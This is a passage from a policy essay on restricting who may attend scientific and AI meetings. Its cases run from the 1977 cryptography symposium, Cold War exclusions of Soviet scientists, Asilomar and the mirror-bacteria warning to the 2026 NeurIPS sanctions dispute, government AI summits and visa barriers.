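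The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence, without first seeking public comment. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and the Harvard Law Review later reported that the government had cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, § 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Citing § 744.22 was odd because the order covered foreign nationals of every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

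Using a model over the internet is also probably not an export. Users send prompts and receive answers, but they never see the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. The Harvard Law Review argues that this is closer to cloud computing, which the bureau has treated as a service outside the rules, than to a release of technology. The government could reply that people can copy some of a model's abilities by training another system on a very large number of its answers, a process called distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably should not make access to a model a release.

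Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, was somewhat more sympathetic to the government's legal position and considered export law a plausible basis for the order. He thought it fitted the weights best, but a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might have fixed the problem. He also noted that export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners' remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument against the order.

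The order imposed a licence requirement on the two models but did not restrict talks or mention conferences or published papers. A foreign researcher could still attend a workshop on Fable 5 and hear about its weaknesses, provided the talk complied with the ordinary export rules. A live demonstration in which foreign attendees typed their own prompts would have been different, because it would have given them access to the model. Nobody could have held one during those weeks, though, because Anthropic had switched the models off for Americans too.

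Rozenshtein suggested that a model's answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Under this theory, a speaker might need a licence to show the answer to foreigners at a closed meeting but would not need one at an open conference. The June letter did not rely on this theory or identify any particular answers or the items they might help someone build.

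## Earlier cases: cryptography, Soviet scientists and dangerous biology

American officials applied export controls to scientific meetings more than forty years before the dispute over Fable 5. They feared that foreign listeners would learn something militarily useful, which is an information hazard even in the narrow sense. The government has since declassified some of the records, and some of the people involved have changed their minds.

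### The 1977 cryptography symposium

In October 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) held a symposium on information theory at Cornell University. The programme included work by Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineering professor, and his students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. A year earlier Hellman and another student, Whitfield Diffie, had published the ideas behind public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key.

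This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American codes. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014), the agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material but regarded their technique as classified anyway.

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, warning that it and the speakers could be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Meyer signed as an IEEE member and gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA.

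Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether the talks were legal. Schwartz thought they were, although under a broad reading of the Act a public talk on cryptography could count as an export of arms. Hellman remembers Schwartz telling him that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

Schwartz also advised against letting the students speak. They were not Stanford employees, so the university would have more trouble justifying paying their legal bills, and a long court case would be harder on a doctoral student than on a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to give the talks anyway. After speaking with their families, they agreed to let Hellman present their work while they stood on the stage. The talks went ahead, and the government took no action.

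The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative and that no NSA official had prompted him. It found no government harassment of researchers, but it did find that vague federal rules created uncertainty that was bad for scholarship. That uncertainty may explain why Meyer's letter was so effective, since even a university lawyer who thought he was wrong could not promise that a court would agree.

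Hellman had tried to avoid the conflict by asking NSA staff which areas of cryptography he should stay out of, but they refused to tell him. A list of forbidden topics would have been sensitive because it would have revealed which methods worried the agency. Bostrom would call that an attention hazard. An organiser who wants to warn speakers away from dangerous subjects has the same difficulty.

Some of the information was also spreading outside the symposium, so keeping a few foreigners out of the Cornell meeting would have done little to contain it. In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA, a public-key system invented at MIT, and its inventors received 7,000 requests for their technical report.

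### Voluntary review and second thoughts

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter. He first sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but it made no progress in Congress, so he settled for a voluntary system in which researchers sent their papers to the agency for comment before publication. By 1982, according to Wallerstein, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under this system and judged that two had implications for national security. The authors and the agency resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction.

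About 4% of the submitted papers raised a concern, although researchers who expected trouble may have been less likely to submit. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would escape review and do serious damage. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group that designed the system, opposed it because he thought voluntary review could become compulsory. The government had previously ordered him to keep one of his inventions secret, under threat of a fine and two years in prison, but withdrew the order in 1978 after protests.

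The review lasted about ten years. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it fell apart as the uses of cryptography multiplied. He said the damage to national security was less dramatic than he had feared, because foreign users were slow to adopt the new methods. In hindsight, he said, he would have asked how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available to protect American companies. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* records that Diffie entered the Cryptologic Hall of Honor in 2020.

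Inman's view deserves weight because he had access to the intelligence and no obvious reason to play down a loss he had warned about. But it is one person's recollection, and outsiders cannot check how much foreign traffic the NSA failed to read. Hellman has not claimed vindication, and said that in the heat of the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right. He turned out to be correct about the need for commercial encryption, but a researcher with the same motives and a more dangerous result would presumably have gone ahead too.

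### Excluding Soviet-bloc scientists in 1980

The law never restricted Hellman's audience, but the American Vacuum Society had less freedom three years later. In February 1980, soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the society was preparing a conference on magnetic bubble memory, which stores data in tiny magnetised regions of a thin film. Wallerstein reports in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* that the government told the society to obtain an export licence before admitting scientists from Communist countries. According to Physics Today, the society had to "disinvite" several of them.

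That same month, the State Department told the organisers of a larger meeting on laser fusion that it would deny visas to eight Soviet scientists. A visa refusal can keep out the same person as a licence requirement, but the government does the excluding itself. The licence requirement made the vacuum society turn away its own guests and left it open to prosecution if it got the rules wrong.

John Vossen, a past president of the society, complained that this made scientific societies act as "cops and censors", and predicted that meetings would dry up. In April 1981 Norman Ramsey wrote to President Reagan on behalf of the American Institute of Physics' governing board, which he chaired. He asked for a clearer definition of an open meeting and for speakers, not organisers, to be responsible for obeying the export rules.

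At the time, the Commerce Department considered a meeting open if anyone could attend and the material had been or would be published. In autumn 1980, FBI agents questioned two organisers of the vacuum society's national symposium to find out whether it qualified. The symposium went ahead because the society happened to publish proceedings for it. The society wanted the exemption to cover talks at any open meeting, whether or not they were published, which is close to today's export rule.

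The vacuum society argued that excluding people protected very little, because companies rarely let employees reveal detailed manufacturing methods to competitors at conferences, and most other useful material soon appeared in print. This is plausible, but the society had an interest in believing it. Testing the claim would require comparing the bubble memory talks with what Soviet engineers already knew and what they could read a year later.

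### Papers withdrawn in San Diego

In August 1982, officials moved from restricting the audience to restricting the talks at the annual technical symposium of the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers (SPIE) in San Diego. Soviet and East European visitors were there, and Defense Department officials feared that papers on subjects such as laser communications and infrared optics would have military significance.

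Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* reports that the night before the meeting, the Commerce Department sent the society's officers a telegram warning that some talks might violate export rules. The next morning, Defense Department representatives called participants into a hotel room one at a time and asked whether the department had paid for their work and whether they had clearance to present it. One engineer said he withdrew because he feared the penalties, though nobody had asked him to. But Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, told Ackland and Atlas in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* that officials had ordered him not to present two papers. He said everything in them came from either the open literature or his own group's experiment.

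Accounts differ on how many papers speakers withdrew. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) gives more than 150 out of 626, as does *Physics Today*. Ackland and Atlas reported more than 90 out of about 500, while a list in the National Academies' *Restricted Classes and Conferences* gives 100 out of 700. These figures put the share between about a seventh and a quarter of the programme.

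Most of the withdrawn papers came from government employees or from work the Defense Department had funded. The department could therefore have reviewed them months earlier through its own funding officers, and the National Academies asked why it had not. By February 1983, Physics Today was reporting that many of the papers would probably be cleared and published in the proceedings. If they were, the visitors from Moscow and Warsaw lost the chance to ask questions but could read much of the research later.

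A similar cancellation followed that month at a fibre-optics meeting in New Orleans. The Army labelled a paper on fibre optics for missiles sensitive, its author withdrew it, and the other two speakers in the session withdrew theirs. Throughout the meeting, Hughes Aircraft used the nearby exhibition hall to display a fibre-optic guidance system that could potentially be used in an anti-tank missile. The Army unit that had objected to the paper did not complain about the display.

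Organisers also began closing sessions to foreigners. *Restricted Classes and Conferences* lists ten further meetings and courses with restrictions between 1983 and January 1986. A 1985 conference on composite materials required proof of US citizenship from all of its more than 500 attendees. At a 1984 materials conference in Albuquerque, organisers closed only 4 of the 20 sessions to foreigners, much like the arrangement at today's military AI workshops. This left most sessions open, but it rested on the assumption that citizenship was a good guide to who would pass information on.

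### The search for leaks through open science

The National Academies report came out a few weeks after the San Diego meeting. A panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, had tried to find out how much American technology was reaching the Soviet Union through open science. The CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave the panel secret briefings, and six members received more detailed ones. The panel had finished deliberating before the meeting, so its findings do not cover what happened there.

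The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of militarily useful American technology, but that scientific communication seemed to account for "a very small part" of it. Intelligence officials said about 70% of the militarily significant technology came through Soviet and East European intelligence organisations, which used both open and secret methods. Most of the rest came through legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations. The National Academies reported that some significant losses were fairly well documented, but that none of those cases involved open scientific communication.

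The panel thought that almost all Soviet technical visitors to the United States should be assumed to have instructions about what to collect. Some abused their status, for example by straying from their agreed field of study or evading travel limits. But the panel could not connect any of these episodes to an improvement in an identifiable Soviet weapon.

One of the intelligence agencies' main concerns was that visitors on long exchanges could acquire tacit know-how by taking part in American research. This concern applies more to laboratory visits than to conferences.

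*Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks* (Hilts, 1982), in *The Washington Post*, reported that the panel could find no evidence that open scientific discussion had damaged US security. That was accurate, but the panel was careful to say how little evidence there was. The committee studying technology losses had received that task only in late 1981. To prove that a talk caused harm, analysts would have to trace the information from an American speaker to a Soviet visitor, then to a design bureau and into a weapon, and they would need enough such cases to generalise. The panel accepted that its negative finding could be interpreted in different ways.

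It nevertheless recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless a technology met four conditions, which the National Academies listed in the report's summary. The field had to be moving quickly from basic science to application. The technology had to have direct military uses, or be dual-use and concern production methods. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. Finally, the United States had to be the only source, or any other sources had to be friendly countries with equally secure controls, so research on a dangerous technology that the Soviet Union could buy elsewhere would stay unrestricted. The last two conditions correspond roughly to H and s in the model of marginal risk.

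In September 1985 the Reagan administration adopted much of this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify any federally funded work that had to be controlled for national security. An official worried about an unclassified talk on basic physics was therefore supposed to have it classified or leave it alone, unless a statute provided otherwise. Much of the San Diego programme was probably too applied to be protected by this rule. The directive also did not end closed sessions, since the list of restricted meetings includes one from January 1986.

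### Asilomar and its guest list

The scientists behind the Asilomar conference chose to restrict attendance themselves, whereas in the other American cases the pressure to restrict came from outside the organising societies. On 24 February 1975, about 150 people met at a conference centre on the Californian coast to discuss recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that researchers hoped to use it to make drugs such as insulin but were terrified of accidentally creating new diseases. Leading researchers had already suspended the experiments they considered most dangerous.

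Attendance was by invitation only. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* counts 153 participants, including 16 members of the press and 4 lawyers. The rest were scientists, mostly American molecular biologists.

One in ten of the guests at Asilomar was a journalist, so the organisers were evidently not trying to keep the science from the public. By the usual account, the reporters agreed to hold their stories until the meeting was over. Such an embargo keeps half-finished arguments out of the next day's newspaper, but it keeps a dangerous method secret for a few days at most. People at Asilomar feared that somebody would do an experiment carelessly, and describing the experiment to more people was part of the remedy.

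Critics have objected to the guest list because nobody from ethics or the social sciences attended. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalled a debate about "the powers and responsibilities of scientists", and nearly all the participants were scientists. People living near the laboratories, who would have been among the first harmed by an accident, had no vote on the safety rules.

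In WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, Capron recalls that the lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead in regulating themselves, others who knew less and cared less about the field would step in. It made sense to invite molecular biologists, because they could judge whether a containment method would work. But they also wanted the research to continue, and a narrow guest list made it easier for them to agree on terms that allowed it.

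The participants agreed almost unanimously that containment should be an essential part of every experiment, and the organisers published their conclusions in *Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). The safety protocols influenced government rules and still matter today. The epidemic that participants feared has not happened, perhaps because the protocols prevented it or because the experiments were less dangerous than they seemed in 1975. A meeting that included ethicists and local residents might have produced stricter rules, the same rules with more public trust, or no agreement at all.

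### The warning about mirror bacteria

A group of biologists faced a choice closer to Bostrom's, because their warning about mirror bacteria could itself have been hazardous. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has built, would be made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. The group worked out its position privately, then in December 2024 published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science* with 38 authors, along with a 299-page technical report.

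Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria might resist many of the immune system's mechanisms. Some of the signatories had spent years working towards the technology they now warned against. The authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Serious scientists therefore shared the concern, but the author list does not show how many others the group consulted or whether anyone declined to sign.

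Publishing the report created what Bostrom would call an idea hazard, because a government with a secret weapons programme could read it and conclude that mirror bacteria were worth pursuing. The group probably had an easier decision than most because it estimated that the technology was 10 to 30 years away. Funders and governments could act on the warning at once, while a malicious reader in 2024 could not use it for a long time. The decision would have been much harder if a competent laboratory could have built the organism within a year.

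The private stage also let the authors challenge each other's reasoning before alarming anyone. It fits the advice on the unilateralist's curse fairly well, since no single worried biologist decided for everybody. But the group still decided for everyone outside it, and if its members had kept quiet, outsiders would not have known there was a decision to dispute.

Accounts differ somewhat on what the group wanted next. Zimmer (2024), in *The New York Times*, reported a call for a ban on research that could lead to mirror bacteria. *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024), a press release from the J. Craig Venter Institute, where some of the authors worked, emphasised a broad conversation among scientists, policymakers and others. The two aims are compatible, though starting with a proposed ban makes the discussion somewhat less open.

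Wider meetings followed, including a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) opens with an "unusual group" in a conference room near the US Capitol. Gillum works in research compliance, and Daemmrich and Vogel study science and society, so the discussion now includes the kind of people who were missing from Asilomar. The mirror-life group settled its own view before inviting others to respond, whereas at Asilomar reporters were in the room with the experts from the start.

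It is too early to judge whether the warning worked. In 2026, even the group's shortest estimate leaves about eight years before anyone could build a mirror bacterium. If nobody ever builds one, the warning may not be the reason. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* says that building one would need a very large investment and that no one has a strong argument for its usefulness, so researchers might have abandoned the idea anyway. The institute also says it is unsure whether mirror bacteria would pose a grave threat.

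### What can be learned without a comparison group

Case histories are good evidence of what can happen. San Diego shows that officials can remove a large part of a conference programme without classifying a single paper, because frightened speakers will withdraw their own work. The 1977 symposium shows that a feared disclosure can be less harmful than a well-informed official expected, which is evidence against the claim that openness about sensitive research always ends badly.

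These histories are much weaker evidence about whether restricting attendance works. If no Soviet weapon ever benefited from the papers withdrawn in San Diego, that could be because the withdrawals succeeded or because the papers were harmless. To tell which, one would need to know what Soviet engineers would have done after hearing the talks.

The Corson panel's finding has a similar weakness. The panel found few known leaks through open science, which could mean that talks convey little of military value, that existing controls had kept the valuable material out of talks, or that leaks had gone untraced. The first explanation seems the most likely for basic research, given how hard the intelligence agencies were looking, but the panel's evidence does not exclude the others.

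Famous cases are also unrepresentative. People remember the San Diego meeting because the officials arrived late and the speakers complained to reporters. If an organiser quietly leaves a suspicious applicant off the list, or a spy takes useful notes and goes home, there may be no public record. Counting the known cases would therefore miss some of the best evidence on both sides.

The partly closed conferences of the 1980s are a poor test of whether excluding Soviet scientists slowed Soviet research. Researchers could compare Soviet progress on the subjects of the four closed sessions in Albuquerque with progress on those of the 16 open ones. But the closed sessions covered advanced composites, which were presumably closed because they mattered to the military, and Soviet intelligence would have pursued those subjects harder through other channels. Any difference in progress could come from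 that extra effort, the difficulty of the subjects or the closure itself. A fair test needs people to miss a meeting for reasons unrelated to how sensitive it is or how much they want to learn.

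## Exclusion by nationality: NeurIPS 2026, government summits and visas

In the 1980s, American organisers closed conference sessions to foreigners because of what they might learn. In March 2026, NeurIPS announced a rule that would have excluded many Chinese institutions, but its stated reason was that US sanctions law left it no choice. The rule lasted four days, though its effects on Chinese researchers have continued.

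### Four days in March

A nonprofit foundation runs NeurIPS from California. On 23 March it published its 2026 handbook for authors and reviewers, in which it said US law prohibited it from providing services, including peer review, editing and publishing, to anyone representing a sanctioned institution. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) preserves the original clause, which ended, "Consequently, we are unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions." A link led to a search tool run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC).

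On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. The federation also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, according to the state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese Association of Automation also called for a boycott the next day and planned to drop NeurIPS from its own list. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a much larger federation, accused NeurIPS of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", as quoted in The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

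Researchers outside China objected too. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* found at least six scholars who had publicly declined invitations to be area chairs, the senior reviewers who each oversee a group of papers. One of them, Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, had been an area chair every year since 2020. He asked why NeurIPS was the only major machine-learning conference with such a policy. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore says she refused to review papers even though no sanctions affected her. Six refusals are few for a conference that had 1,985 area chairs the year before (NeurIPS, 2025), but some people probably declined without posting about it.

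NeurIPS at first defended the rule as legally required and said it was seeking legal advice. Then, on 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the conference. Some accounts put this a day earlier, but CAST's *Statement* (2026) gives the 27th as both its date and the day the measure took effect.

NeurIPS apologised later the same day. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said that the search tool covered far more restrictions than it had to follow. The new text, on NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, bars only people and organisations on the SDN list, plus anyone NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" one of them. (The page places OFAC in the State Department, which is also a mistake.)

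The apology came within hours of CAST's announcement, but the boycott may not have been the only reason NeurIPS backed down. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that China's supply of papers and reviewers gave it real leverage, but also credits critics elsewhere and the foundation's worry about its reputation. NeurIPS's own account could also be true. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that earlier NeurIPS rules had barred only organisations on the SDN list, so the apology restored the old policy. The foundation may have made an honest mistake that it would have noticed later, or not at all, without the outcry.

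### Which companies the rule covered

Press accounts disagreed about which Chinese companies were on which list. Reuters (2026), writing before the apology, said the policy effectively barred Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Yicai Global (2026) said NeurIPS had excluded institutions on the US "entity list", which a different department maintains. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) put Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision on the SDN list. If the digest were right, all five would still be barred after the apology.

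The digest is wrong. The Treasury has those five companies on a separate list, the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List. Americans may review papers from companies on that list but may not trade the companies' securities.

The history of NeurIPS also suggests that Huawei was not on the SDN list. Huawei used to sponsor the conference, and its researchers regularly presented there, in years when NeurIPS already barred organisations on the list. An American foundation could not lawfully have taken Huawei's money if the company had been listed.

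| List | Kept by | What it mainly restricts | NeurIPS submissions under the corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Treasury | Nearly all dealings with US persons | Barred, along with affiliates |
| Non-SDN Chinese military-industrial complex list | Treasury | Trading the companies' securities | Allowed |
| Entity List | Commerce | Exporting US goods, software and technology to them without a licence | Allowed, unless also on the SDN list |

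WIRED reported that the database behind the link included the Entity List, but OFAC's search tool covers the Treasury's lists, and the Commerce Department maintains the Entity List. The lists are easy to confuse because Huawei and many other Chinese technology companies are on both the Entity List and a Treasury list.

The corrected rule still excludes people. Global Times and Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, both put the number of Chinese entities on the SDN list at about 873, but neither explains the count. If the count is roughly right, the rule still bars about that many Chinese entities. Most are probably not AI laboratories, because the United States has used the list mainly against targets such as terrorist groups, drug traffickers and companies that help other sanctioned parties.

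A case reported at ICLR illustrates the narrower rule. According to Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions*, the conference accepted a paper for a talk and then rejected it because its authors had done the work at a Russian AI institute that the Treasury added to the SDN list in August 2024. The account relies on a social-media post. If it is accurate, NeurIPS was not the only major conference excluding papers because of sanctions, although NeurIPS's March wording was much broader.

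No court has decided whether peer review counts as a service that sanctions law forbids, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. According to The Transmitter, OFAC reversed a ruling in 2004 that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. NeurIPS may therefore still be excluding more people than the law requires. Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least say whether they had asked for an exemption.

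### Compliance, not dangerous papers

NeurIPS gave legal compliance as its only reason for barring the institutions, and never claimed that their papers were dangerous. Its rules on dangerous research are elsewhere in the same handbook. NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to consider whether people could use their work to injure or kill, and refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the responsible-disclosure procedures of the system's owner, and anyone releasing a model with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards.

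Unlike these ethics rules, which depend on a paper's content, the eligibility rule depends on who wrote it. Under the March wording, a Huawei paper on compressing photographs would have been ineligible, while a paper from an unlisted university on attacking AI systems would have gone to reviewers as usual.

The ban would also have been poorly suited to containing information. A submission passes knowledge from the sanctioned institution to everyone else. The clause covered reviewing, editing and publishing but did not mention attendance, so as worded, a Huawei engineer could still have bought a ticket and listened to every talk. An organiser worried about what Huawei might learn would have barred its engineers from attending but allowed their submissions.

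### After the apology

The Wire China reported in April that CAST was still refusing to recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers, even though NeurIPS had changed its position. Formally, the refusal is fairly narrow. Researchers cannot cite the papers as representative achievements when applying for CAST-funded projects, but CAST will still acknowledge the papers' influence if the relevant Chinese society evaluates them. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* predicts wider damage to careers, because other institutions in China consider CAST's recognition when deciding on grants and promotions.

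Some researchers seem to have feared consequences beyond the written rule. One Chinese scientist, a former NeurIPS area chair, told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit because people might judge submitting "politically incorrect" and hold it against them later. Another was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different countries and companies and faced different risks. Both were anonymous, and two accounts are too few to establish how many researchers stayed away. The former area chair also said that national bodies had approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss making those conferences more competitive.

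How many papers NeurIPS would lose in a full boycott depends on how one counts Chinese papers. The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and its other figures for that year. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* attributes 12–15% of accepted papers to institutions in mainland China, which would be roughly 630 to 790. An analysis by *The Economist*, cited by WIRED, found that about half the papers came from researchers with a Chinese academic background, many of whom now work abroad and have less reason to care about CAST's position.

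The lower figure, 15%, looks too low. WIRED reports that Tsinghua University alone was on 390 NeurIPS papers in 2025, about 7% of the total. An analysis cited by The Wire China also found that China had overtaken the United States in papers presented, and a 15% share would probably not be enough for that. The estimates may differ because some analysts split a paper among its authors' institutions and others count it once for each institution.

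The Sydney meeting opens on 6 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how many Chinese researchers will attend. Early signs for the conference as a whole are healthy. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, which it called a significant increase on the previous year, and accepted 102 across its three sites, up from 63 workshops in 2025. But these totals do not show where the proposers work, and growth elsewhere could easily hide a fall in proposals from China. A better test would compare main-track submissions from mainland institutions in 2025 and 2026. Even that comparison would need care, because the separation was under way before March. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney told The Wire China that US–Chinese collaboration on AI papers had peaked in 2019.

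### China at government meetings

Governments choose which delegations to invite, so they can exclude a country without citing a sanctions list. Britain had to decide whether to invite China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it left out one of the leading AI nations. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

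His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that the Chinese government saw AI as a means of state control, that nobody could expect it to keep to what the summit agreed, and that Britain should work with its allies instead. Her objection was mainly about trust and values, so it would have applied equally to a summit where nobody revealed anything technical.

Sunak kept the invitation to China. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, and signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about the risks of advanced AI. On the second day, the British government in effect held a separate, smaller meeting for practical work. The governments and companies in that group, which did not include China, backed plans for governments to help test new models before release.

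The United States took the narrow approach in November 2024, when it hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network's members were nine countries and the European Union, but not China.

China had not designated a safety institute, but a rule limiting the network to governments with one does not fully explain its exclusion, because Kenya and Australia were members without one. A better argument for leaving China out is that institute staff compare methods for testing models, and sometimes weaknesses they have found, which they might not discuss in front of a rival government. Of the decisions about China described here, this is the one most plausibly explained by an information hazard, because the meeting was small and technical and some of its content might not have been available anywhere else.

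However, Chinese companies build some of the most capable models, and a testing method they had no part in designing may have little influence on them. Excluding the whole country also keeps out Chinese researchers who work on safety. As a compromise, organizers could invite China to the sessions on published test methods and limit discussion of unpatched weaknesses to a smaller group.

This division largely held in 2025. China attended the Paris AI summit that February and signed the declaration, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. Around the same time, it announced its own counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, but this did not bring it into the network. So China could generally expect a place at the large summits, where governments negotiate public statements, but not at the meetings where a few of them compare tests.

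### Visas and second sites

Conference organisers have no say over whether an author with an accepted paper and a ticket can enter the host country. NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2026* (2026) tells attendees that each host government alone decides who may enter, and that even someone with a US visa may face extra screening at the airport.

Australia's entry procedure is easier for holders of certain passports, who can use a simple electronic system. Everyone else needs a visitor visa. NeurIPS advises these applicants to include evidence of past foreign travel and of attendance at similar events, but a student going to her first international conference may have neither.

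For the United States, attendees have to buy a registration before they can get an invitation letter, though they can cancel if the visa is refused. NeurIPS warns workshop authors that they will very likely not get a visa decision in time if they wait for their paper to be accepted before applying. The safest course is therefore to pay, collect the documents and apply before knowing whether the paper will be accepted.

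These checks have little to do with AI. The supporting documents that NeurIPS recommends for the US interview are meant to show that the visitor has ties at home and will leave afterwards. Officials can refuse a visa to protect technology, as they did with the eight Soviet laser scientists in 1980, but a refused applicant may never learn whether the officer was worried about technology or overstaying.

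Counts of refused visas leave out people who never apply, much as EA Global's approval rate leaves out people who didn't apply because they expected a rejection. Roudi, who was born in Iran, has never been to NeurIPS, partly because of the time it takes an Iranian to apply for a US visa. He told The Transmitter that he didn't think any of these conferences were worth it. The most useful figure would be, for each nationality, the share of accepted papers whose authors wanted to present in person but could not.

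NeurIPS has responded by adding sites. In 2025 it ran an official second location in Mexico City. WebMobi's *NeurIPS Announces Second Physical Location in Mexico City* (2025) reports that the organisers added it because of "skyrocketing attendance" and because some people had trouble getting visas when there was only one location. The site was expected to draw about 500 people. A post on the forum CSPaper said authors who could not get to San Diego would have priority.

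The second site, Mexico City, was much smaller than San Diego. It had 8 workshops to San Diego's 55 and 1 competition to 18, although the gap in tutorials was narrower, at 6 to 14. Someone who went there because of a visa problem could present a paper but would miss most of the people and sessions at the main site. If the contacts made at a conference matter more than the talks, missing those people is a large part of the harm caused by the visa problem.

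The 2026 arrangement goes further, with a main meeting in Sydney and satellites in Atlanta and Paris. *Towards decentralized ML conferences* (2025) had argued for regional hubs as a way to offer more visa options, shorter journeys and better discussions. Three host countries give an author three chances at a visa only if the author can choose among them. NeurIPS asks presenting authors which site they prefer, and where a site is full it allots places by a partly random process that takes "necessity and preference" into account, but it does not define necessity. Each author's place is guaranteed only at the allotted site, which the author cannot change afterwards. An Iranian researcher sent to Atlanta would be worse off than one sent to Paris, so it matters a good deal whether the organisers treat visa trouble as a necessity.

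Moving a conference abroad also doesn't exempt it from US sanctions. The NeurIPS foundation is subject to US law wherever it holds the conference, which is why some researchers wanted the foundation itself to leave the country. A foundation based elsewhere would have to follow its own government's rules. For Sydney, NeurIPS already refers attendees to an Australian sanctions list as well as the American one.

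### Limits from the Chinese side

Chinese researchers can also find it hard to leave China. CAST's decision in March withdrew one source of funding for travel to Sydney and offered it for other conferences instead, though it did not forbid anyone to go. A well-funded company laboratory could do without that money more easily than a doctoral student could.

Direct travel restrictions are harder to document. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information about the country's progress. Such disclosures would be an information hazard in Bostrom's broad sense. In March 2026 Reuters mentioned reports that China had barred two executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while regulators reviewed its $2 billion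 sale to Meta. That case concerned a business deal, so it is weak evidence about academic travel.

The Chinese authorities have not published a figure for how many researchers such instructions affect. American academics describe a similar but milder caution. Mengye Ren of New York University, who was communications chair for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university, though he mentioned no rule against it.

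## Natural experiments on attending or being shut out

Both the danger and the benefit of admitting more people depend partly on whether meetings teach them things they could not easily learn elsewhere. Comparing conference attendees with non-attendees won't settle this, because attendees tend to have more money, better contacts and more finished work, and would probably publish more even if there were no conferences.

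Ideally, researchers would admit applicants at random and follow both those admitted and those turned away for years. Organisers seldom allow that, so economists look for natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a war or a storm determines who misses a meeting.

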